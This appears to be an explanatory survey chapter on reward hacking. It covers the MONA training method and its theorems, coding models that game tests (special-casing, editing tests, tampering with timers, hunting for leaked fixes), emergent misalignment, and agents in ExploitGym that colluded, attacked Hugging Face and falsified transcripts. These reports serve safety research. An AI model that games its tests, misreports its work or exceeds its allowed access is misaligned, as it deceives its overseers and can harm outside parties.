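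Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. This fits the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues that the short horizon prevents hacks and the approval makes the agent competent.

In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could set the horizon just below it. Outside a grid world nobody will know that length, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

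They also trained neural networks on the grid with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data files that Google DeepMind released. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% and no hacking.

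Farquhar and colleagues ran another test of whether MONA does more than keep agents from discovering a hack. They started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. They ran this three times with similar results.

### The theorem about control incentives

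Farquhar and colleagues also describe formally what MONA changes, using a causal diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. An agent has a control incentive on an item if it could get more of what it optimizes by controlling that item. An earlier result about such diagrams shows that this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the item, to a reward that the agent optimizes.

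In the diagram, the action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ that results from it, and each state affects the next. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward rⱼ counts, and a path leads to each of them:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. In one such path in Camera Dropbox, pushing a box into the camera's view blocks the camera, the episode continues, and the agent gets the point for the second box.

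Under MONA, only the immediate reward rᴵ and the approval rᴬ for the current step count when training reinforces the action:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵ

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬ

Blocking the camera still makes a second point possible later, but the agent no longer optimizes for that point when it moves the first box, because no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts toward that move. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing aᵢ has control incentives on sᵢ and on the two rewards for that step, but none on later states or rewards.

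The proof takes a few lines because the diagram already contains most of the assumptions, and the theorem applies only where the diagram is accurate. A MONA agent still has an incentive to raise rᴬ by making its action look more useful to the overseer than it is, for instance by giving a misleading explanation. The theorem concerns what training encourages, so it can't rule out that a policy hacks for some other reason.

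### When approval depends on the outcome

The arrow into rᴬ has to come from the action as the overseer sees it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues tested an arrow from later events instead, using the loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary.

The frozen copy learns nothing during training, so the agent can't work out a shared code with its future self. But the copy still responds to summaries predictably, and the correct decisions still follow nationality exactly, so a summary that led the copy to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones earned the highest approval. The agents soon learned to write such summaries, and the nationality swap again changed the decisions.

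The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the agent to have an incentive to control the approval reward. In this version, approval depended on the loan decision, so the agent had an incentive to control that decision too.

Farquhar and colleagues order possible designs by how much the approval depends on the action's actual consequences, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer produces the approval | Main drawback |
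|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Depends on how well the overseer can judge plans |
| Delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecast may include the gains from a hack without saying so |
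| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The frozen copy belongs in the fourth row. Farquhar and colleagues favour the option in the second row for most purposes, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised. They used this option for the two language-model tasks.

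The prediction market is a difficult case. Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about the paper, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, lists it among the acceptable sources of approval. But in the loan environment, traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, expect a high reward, and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve a hack that no trader had any reason to mention.

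A strict ban on seeing results would be impractical in some tasks. In the discussion under the blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, says he would let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks the wrong link on a restaurant's site, the overseer can then see which page opened. This gives up a little of the separation between the overseer's judgment and the results to avoid many trivial errors.

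### What MONA costs

As in the unit-test environment, a MONA agent will usually score lower than an ordinary agent on the reward that developers measure, and the benefit shows up only in a separate evaluation. A company that didn't run that evaluation would see only the lower score.

Some of the lost reward would have come from good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, AlphaGo's unconventional move against Lee Sedol. An overseer rating it in advance would probably have rated it badly, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, where the reward is sound, this would be a pure loss. Where the reward may be faulty, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be either brilliant or a hack. The overseer may be unable to tell which, and MONA gives up both kinds of plan.

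The agent can still surpass its overseers to some degree. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would collect from the next state onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step, the agent picks the best move on the assumption that the expert will then take over. But the theorem supports a claim about capability rather than safety, because it measures success by the environment's reward, which may be faulty, and the approval it assumes is a calculation of future reward, close to the design that brought the loan hack back.

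A commenter on the blog post asked why not let the overseer choose the actions. Shah answered that in both language-model tasks the true reward rose during MONA training, so the trained agent outperformed the model it started from. In the loan task, that starting model was also the overseer, though part of the training signal came from other sources, such as whether the loan decision was correct.

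Developers also have to decide how much the agent may do in one step. The natural unit may be a single reply in a conversation or a single request to a website. If the coding agent had written its tests and its function in one message, the repeated test and the stub would have formed a single-step hack, and MONA would have reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and, by a safe margin, too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, those steps might be very small.

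A longer horizon generally makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that considers only the next reward earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent does better because the choice that looks best immediately also happens to be best in the long run.

Hacks can also arise by luck, when an early step that looks useful for honest reasons happens to prepare one. Suppose a MONA agent in Camera Dropbox has pushed a box in front of the camera by chance, and the first box has already gone into the hole unseen. Pushing in the second still earns 1 point at once, because MONA keeps the immediate reward, and only strong disapproval from the overseer would outweigh it. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches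 for hacks, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a plan that looks good over a long period but turns out badly. Their reasoning seems sound for elaborate plans but less so for simple ones.

### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

Several of these problems appear in Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. One of Ngo's arguments is about competitiveness. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor can withhold reward until the reply shows whether the email was a good idea, and the training algorithm then passes the credit back. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email immediately, so the supervisor must predict its consequences and may be much worse at this than the agent.

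Ngo also doubts that approval is safer once it is good enough to be useful. A supervisor who approves of any action that seems likely to produce more berries is in effect computing the future reward and giving it to the agent early. The agent then learns to do whatever produces more berries, including gathering resources and influence that help with almost any goal.

The usual answer is that people don't approve actions based on one number. A supervisor who saw an agent trying to seize control of a country to pick more berries would object, however large the expected harvest. This works as long as the supervisor can recognize the bad plan from its individual steps. It is weaker when every step looks sensible, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA could fail this way.

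A supervisor could avoid the first problem by waiting to see how an episode turns out before rating its actions. Ngo points out that this makes manipulation possible again. If a series of actions misleads the supervisor into admiring the final result, the supervisor will rate all of those actions highly, and training will reinforce them just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The experiment with the frozen loan reviewer later produced this kind of result.

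Ngo also argues that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. Language models are trained to predict the next word, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An agent might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits it to a long plan, even though the reward did not encourage that plan. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern. MONA offers little protection against it because MONA acts on the training signal, and this problem is closer to inner misalignment.

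### Advice for the systems of early 2025

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for training the AI systems of early 2025. They thought patching the reward would still be enough for those systems, and they advised better monitoring first. Shah said in the discussion that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind. The advice therefore depends on how common and how visible the hacking is, and both can change quickly.

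They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They write that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor misses. The analogy is plausible, though the reversed monitor shows that the loan hack can arise without this selection pressure.

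Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find the hack. In an environment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each could outbid the other in half of them, so they could have agreed to take turns winning for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents this. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signals in their opening bids, but eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the learning setup, since the episodes were much longer and two agents were learning at once.

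### Follow-up with learned approval

According to a comment under the blog post, the core team moved on to other projects soon after the paper and hoped that others would try MONA on tasks that nobody had chosen for their loopholes. Heath's 2026 study instead returns to Camera Dropbox to examine the approval, which Farquhar and colleagues had computed from a policy that already solved the task. Heath computed it with two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the first probability minus the second.

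In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared to 99.9% with the original approval. Heath attributes this to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. At up to 50 steps per episode, 1,536 steps may be little more than 30 full episodes. Most of the configurations had a single run, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, as Heath acknowledges. The result doesn't show whether longer training would teach the agent the intended behaviour or teach it to block the camera.

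Heath reran the simpler value-iteration version but not the original neural-network runs, so the rates from Google DeepMind's files add no independent evidence.

The classifiers also avoid the problem MONA was designed for, because training them requires someone to label examples of hacked behaviour. This is easy in a grid with two boxes and a camera, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognize a hack.

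## Coding models that gamed real tests in 2025 and 2026

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately put loopholes in their MONA environments, but developers of commercial coding models have run into similar behaviour without planning it. In a typical training environment, the model receives a snapshot of a real software project and a description of a bug. It edits the code, a program runs a hidden set of tests, and the model gets a reward if they pass. Nobody has to read the code, so a developer can repeat this on a huge scale. But passing the tests is only a proxy for fixing the bug. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists known ways to pass without a fix, including editing or deleting the tests, writing special code for the inputs they use, and ending the program early with a success signal.

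### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its special cases

The AI company Anthropic described test gaming by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. When the model worked as an agent, editing files and running tests by itself, it occasionally hard-coded the values the tests expected and sometimes changed the tests to match its code's output.

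The model usually added special cases for tests late in a task. It first tried several general solutions, ran the tests and debugged the failures, and turned to special cases only after failing repeatedly, particularly when the tests had conflicting requirements. It often labelled a special case openly, with a code comment naming the test it was for.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Its staff noticed the special cases in evaluations, and its automated classifiers found the same pattern in training transcripts. User testing had missed the behaviour because it is rare in normal use and mostly appears after several failed attempts. A check of the model's written reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts also missed it, presumably because few of those prompts involved failing tests.

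Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough anyway. In another experiment in the system card, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. When the hint was grading code that contained the answer, the model's reasoning never mentioned using it, on either of two question sets. When the hint was a person's suggestion, the reasoning mentioned using it in 67% of cases on one set and 55% on the other. Copying an answer from visible grading code is only loosely similar to gaming a software test, but a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed every case of this copying.

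Anthropic changed the training before launch and says this significantly reduced special-casing in typical use. It calls the fix partial and gives no rates, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. It also advises customers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported more elaborate behaviour in June 2025. According to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), METR gave models such as OpenAI's o3 the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, and some models tampered with the clock the scorer used to time their programs. This is closer to reward tampering than special-casing is, because it corrupts the measurement itself. Gui adds that METR saw models find leaked solutions and copy the grader's answers. METR observed all of this in evaluations after training.

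*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* supports METR's finding about o3. It compares five models on four scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench. o3 hacked by far the most, often even when told not to. Another language model judged the results using a single prompt, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

Evidence from ordinary use is much scarcer. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer who complained online that a coding assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug. One complaint shows that customers can run into the problem, but not how often they do.

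### Tests that contradict the task

Passing a test suite doesn't show whether a model solved the task or cheated, so measuring the rate of cheating usually means reading a lot of code. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. For example, if the task is to write a function that doubles a number, an ordinary test checks that 2 gives 4. The "one-off" version of the benchmark changes the expected answer to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects 5, so the tests also contradict each other. The instructions give priority to the written task, so a model that passes has almost certainly taken a shortcut. The pass rate therefore measures how often the model cheats, and the ideal score is 0%.

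The researchers built 349 tasks of each version from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, and 103 of each from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. They used a language model to change the tests. For the bugs, they then removed any changed test that passed with the known correct fix or with no fix at all. They tested eight models, gave them access to the test files and allowed several submissions. They instructed the models in the prompt to leave the tests alone and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why.

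GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the one-off bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 3 of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9%). The tools may explain part of this gap. Models working on bugs could run commands and edit files, and Zhong and colleagues found that such set-ups generally led to more cheating. They suspect that developers do much of their training in similar set-ups.

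Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting bugs. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their code detected the test and returned the expected answer, some gave a different answer the second time it received the same input, and some returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original bug was, the more often the models cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the code, which is harder to get in a complicated project.

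Passing an impossible test may not always be cheating, because written descriptions go out of date and a programmer may reasonably treat the tests as the better record of what the customer wants. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this kind of reason in one run, where it was asked to make a web framework use the new names of two database settings but the altered test expected an old name to take precedence. The model wrote code that passed and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether it invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

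The strict prompt weakens this objection, because it included instructions for what to do when a test was wrong. A misunderstanding also can't explain why a model edited a test after being explicitly told not to. Honest confusion may explain some of the 76%, but probably not most of it.

### Prompts, exits and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much several simple changes reduced cheating. All the figures below come from conflicting tests.

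| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | Bugs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | Bugs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Bugs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
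| Option to stop and call for a person | Bugs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but reduced it only modestly on the bug-fixing tasks, which are closer to real work. A developer who tested a prompt only on small exercises could badly overestimate its effect on real work.

The option to stop helped much more on the bugs. The strict prompt already told the models to stop if they found a faulty test, but the program around them kept reporting failed tests and asking for another submission. In the new version, a model could end the run at once by submitting a short phrase. GPT-5 and o3 then usually stopped cheating. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, and Zhong and colleagues don't explain why.

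Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at fixing ordinary bugs. Making the tests read-only preserved the models' honest performance. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't prevent a model from writing code that treats the tests as special cases. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary bugs across all the models from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

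Other language models, used as monitors, detected 86–89% of cheating runs on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug-fixing tasks. They failed to recognize backward compatibility as an excuse for cheating.

A company can use any of these measures without retraining its model. They change the conditions the model works in, but they don't change what it learned in training.

### Misalignment that spread beyond the tests

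Learning to game tests may affect more than a model's code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of some reward hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where those hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to coding tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models on the bad behaviour directly.

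Outsiders could not check the result directly, since Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and training environments private. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with public models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models on competitive programming problems with three working hacks. In one setting, the prompt included a description of the hacks and a request not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most training runs. In the other setting, the models had first been trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention them. Both Olmo models, whose training data is fully public, learned to hack, but neither of OpenAI's public GPT-OSS models did.

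The wider misalignment was uneven. In the setting with invented documents, the most misaligned model, a small Olmo, averaged 12.8% over six evaluations. It scored 65% on an evaluation of whether it would frame a colleague, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points (65 ÷ 6). A control model with the same training but no working hacks also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it is unclear how much of the small model's score came from hacking. The larger Olmo scored about 6%, but its increase over the control was clearer.

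The documents may also have contributed to the misalignment. Anthropic found no rise in misalignment from the documents alone, but Golechha and colleagues found a rise in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning. In a run that accidentally combined the prompt with the documents, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. So the link between hacking and wider misalignment appears in some public models, but it is much less consistent than the hacking itself.

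Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training. Golechha and colleagues also found that with a larger penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and they showed less misalignment in the evaluations. A developer might therefore see honest-looking reasoning and better evaluation results from a model that was still gaming its tests.

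One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. A model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so training should be less likely to reinforce a general habit of ignoring them. In a 2025 post about the method, Anthropic cites Tan and colleagues, who found that it prevented emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues, who found that using such prompts during reinforcement learning also reduced the hacking. Anthropic adds that it is hard to predict which prompts will work and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

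### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

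METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. With its standard set-up, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. For example, the model used its intermediate submissions in one task to learn about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

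METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

All three ways of scoring the cheating runs have faults. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as the same skill as working it out. Excluding them removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers robust. It relied on the general trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

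This was an evaluation, so the model got no reward for cheating. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The following month, gaming an evaluation led to an attack on a real company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in.

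The agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared system, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

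METR concludes that the agents seemed to launch the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had already worked out how to generate the right flag for any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts too and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fake a proper break-in, falsify their records or interfere with the grading.

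As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not built such a check, and the generated flags would have passed. The agents had therefore attacked an outside company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. So removing the reward for one shortcut, or just appearing to, can push an agent towards a worse one. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined also contained small falsified passages, which makes transcripts less reliable as evidence.

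METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The broad conclusion seems sound, since attempts to fool the scorer dominated the message board for days, but the exact counts are less certain.

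The impossible tasks resemble those in ImpossibleBench, where giving GPT-5 and o3 a way to stop greatly reduced their cheating. It would be useful to know whether the same option would have kept the ExploitGym agents from looking for one another.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking in training could produce this kind of behaviour. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They regard this run as a plausible stand-in for a normal one in which nobody had made a serious effort to prevent hacking.

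The model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to game its rewards in training. Then, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it broke into the surrounding systems to look for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it attacked outside infrastructure that it had already described as real. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

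Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved where there was no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was protecting itself or pursuing reward beyond the current task. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. Their caution is justified because the comparison with the earlier checkpoint doesn't separate the effect of hacking from the effect of much more training, and a result from deliberately bad environments can't show what happened in OpenAI's training.

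### Searching for an answer that isn't there

A coding model can also game a test by finding the official fix. Training and test environments often start from a full copy of a public software project, reset to an earlier date. The copy may still contain the project's later history, including the fix. In 2025, people reported that Claude 4 and other agents were reading this history on SWE-bench. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, which makes a code editor, in which one leading model found the fix rather than working it out in most of its successful runs. Its score fell substantially when Cursor removed the history and cut off internet access.

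Gui tested whether models would still search for answers when none were available. He gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, with three runs per task. The models could read the code but not change it, had no network access, and received a project history with all later material removed. He measured attempts rather than successes, checking the transcripts for three kinds: looking for later versions of the project, searching its internal storage for deleted history, and searching the rest of the computer.

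Nearly all the models made such attempts. Each of the two MiniMax models did so on nine of the ten tasks from the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on six. In one run, DeepSeek's reasoning included statements that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copy. The model searched several places for the fix, found nothing and went back to the task.

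Gui's method flagged Claude Opus 4.8 on only one of the 20 tasks, for looking at installed packages, which he considers ordinary work on that task. He did not test GPT models, because they were incompatible with his software.

Some of the behaviour Gui counts is defensible. An engineer fixing a bug would sensibly check whether a newer version already fixes it, so Gui gives that kind of search his lowest severity rating. Searching an entire computer for hidden tests is harder to excuse. Gui's explanation, that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answer, is plausible but untested, since he trained no models.

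Gui found more attempts on the tasks where models' results varied most from run to run, which he treats as the hardest. ImpossibleBench measured something different, so its results only seem to contradict his. A stuck model has a reason to look for the official fix, but a model can get around an impossible test only if it understands the project well enough.

### Whether the rates have fallen

Reward hacking rates seem to have fallen in Anthropic's models, though not steadily. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than either the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the newer Claude Opus 4. Zhong and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gui's result for Opus 4.8 fits the trend. Gui worked independently of the developers. Zhong and colleagues had support from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others,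 and one of the three researchers works at Anthropic.

Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of the time on them and the newer Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 37.5% and 20%. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. In that case, the models hacked 18 and 15 times without the prompt, a difference that could easily be chance, and 15 and 8 times with it, which is stronger but still weak evidence of progress.

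Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) originally reported incorrect results for the company's impossible tasks. Anthropic published the correct results in a later document that August and fixed the system card in September.

OpenAI's models show no comparable decline. o3 hacked more than the older o1-preview, OpenAI's models improved less across generations on ImpossibleBench than Claude models did, and GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record a year after METR warned about o3. But nobody has run the same test on every generation from either company, and small changes in a prompt can change the rates a lot.

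METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems too. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

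## Why gaming recurs

The racing boat, the Lego arm and the coding models had different designers and training methods, and listing such cases can't explain why they all went wrong. Since 2022, some researchers have proved theorems about which proxy rewards an agent could exploit. Others have trained agents on flawed rewards, made the optimization stronger step by step, and measured how the true reward changed.

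### When a proxy can be hacked

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two rewards over a set of policies that an agent might adopt. Let J(π) be the return that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

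A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if the set of policies contains no pair π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A switch that leaves either return unchanged doesn't make them hackable.

Suppose a boat must choose at the start of each race whether to finish, loop in a lagoon or idle, and can't switch later. The true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. The proxy is the game's score. The table reuses the invented scores from the Coast Runners example for two cases, one where the lagoon targets reappear quickly and one where they reappear slowly.

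| Policy | True return | Points, fast targets | Points, slow targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Loop | 0 | 36 | 27 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fast targets, switching from finishing to looping raises the score from 30 to 36 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0, so the score is hackable with respect to the true return. With slow targets, no switch among the three policies (finishing, looping and idling) raises the score while lowering the true return. Looping scores more than idling, but both have a true return of 0.

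If the boat chooses at random, finishing half its races and idling in the rest, it averages 15 points and a true return of 0.5. Switching to constant looping raises the score to 27 and lowers the true return to 0. Allowing random choice therefore makes the slow-target score hackable, even though the scoring rule is the same.

Lowering the value of the loop doesn't solve this. Suppose looping earned 1 point. A boat that finished 2% of its races and idled in the others would average 0.6 points, with a true return of 0.02. Switching to the loop would again raise its score and lower its true return. The problem disappears only if the loop earns exactly 0 points, the same as idling. The score then ranks all policies, including random ones, exactly as the true reward does.

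### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. (Skalse and colleagues mention only the trivial case in their abstract.)

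The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Think of a map on which every policy is a point and the visit counts are its coordinates. Each reward then has one uphill direction, which is the same everywhere on the map. If the uphill directions of two rewards differ at all, some step leads up on one and down on the other. Stochastic policies fill a whole region of the map, with room to move in every direction, so the agent always has such a step available somewhere.

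Ruling out bad policies doesn't help. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies with near-optimal return and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets also contains some policy along with every small variation of it.

Designers can still choose among equivalent reward functions. They can double every reward, or add the potential-based shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, without changing the ranking of policies.

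Deterministic policies always take the same action in the same state. A finite environment has only finitely many of them, so they are separate points on the map and don't fill a region. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in their visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The slow-target score was such a proxy when the boat was limited to deterministic policies, but it became hackable once the boat could choose at random.

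"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because switching from one fixed plan to another never earns the robot more proxy reward while leaving the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. Roughly, a designer can leave details out without making the proxy hackable if all of them together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

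The result for finite sets proves that an unhackable proxy exists, but not how to find it in a complicated task. It is also of limited use for language models, which usually sample their words from a learned distribution, so the stricter theorem is the relevant one.

### What the theorem leaves open

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. With the one-point loop, the score is hackable with respect to the true reward, but finishing earns 30 points, so any training that worked well would produce a boat that finishes. The switch that raises the score but lowers the true reward is between two poor policies, and a successful agent would use neither.

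The definition also doesn't account for how likely training is to produce a given switch from one policy to another, or how much harm the switch does. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because there could be a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. Switching from that policy to one that cleans the dishes would earn more proxy reward and be much worse for the world, but nobody expects a robot to discover the first policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest ignoring small losses or weighting each switch by its probability of occurring in training.

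*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers worry about. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The one-point loop is harmless by this standard, because optimizing the score ends with a boat that finishes.

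The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a designer can safely optimize an imperfect proxy without limit, but it doesn't show which proxies will fail, since that depends on the path training takes.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

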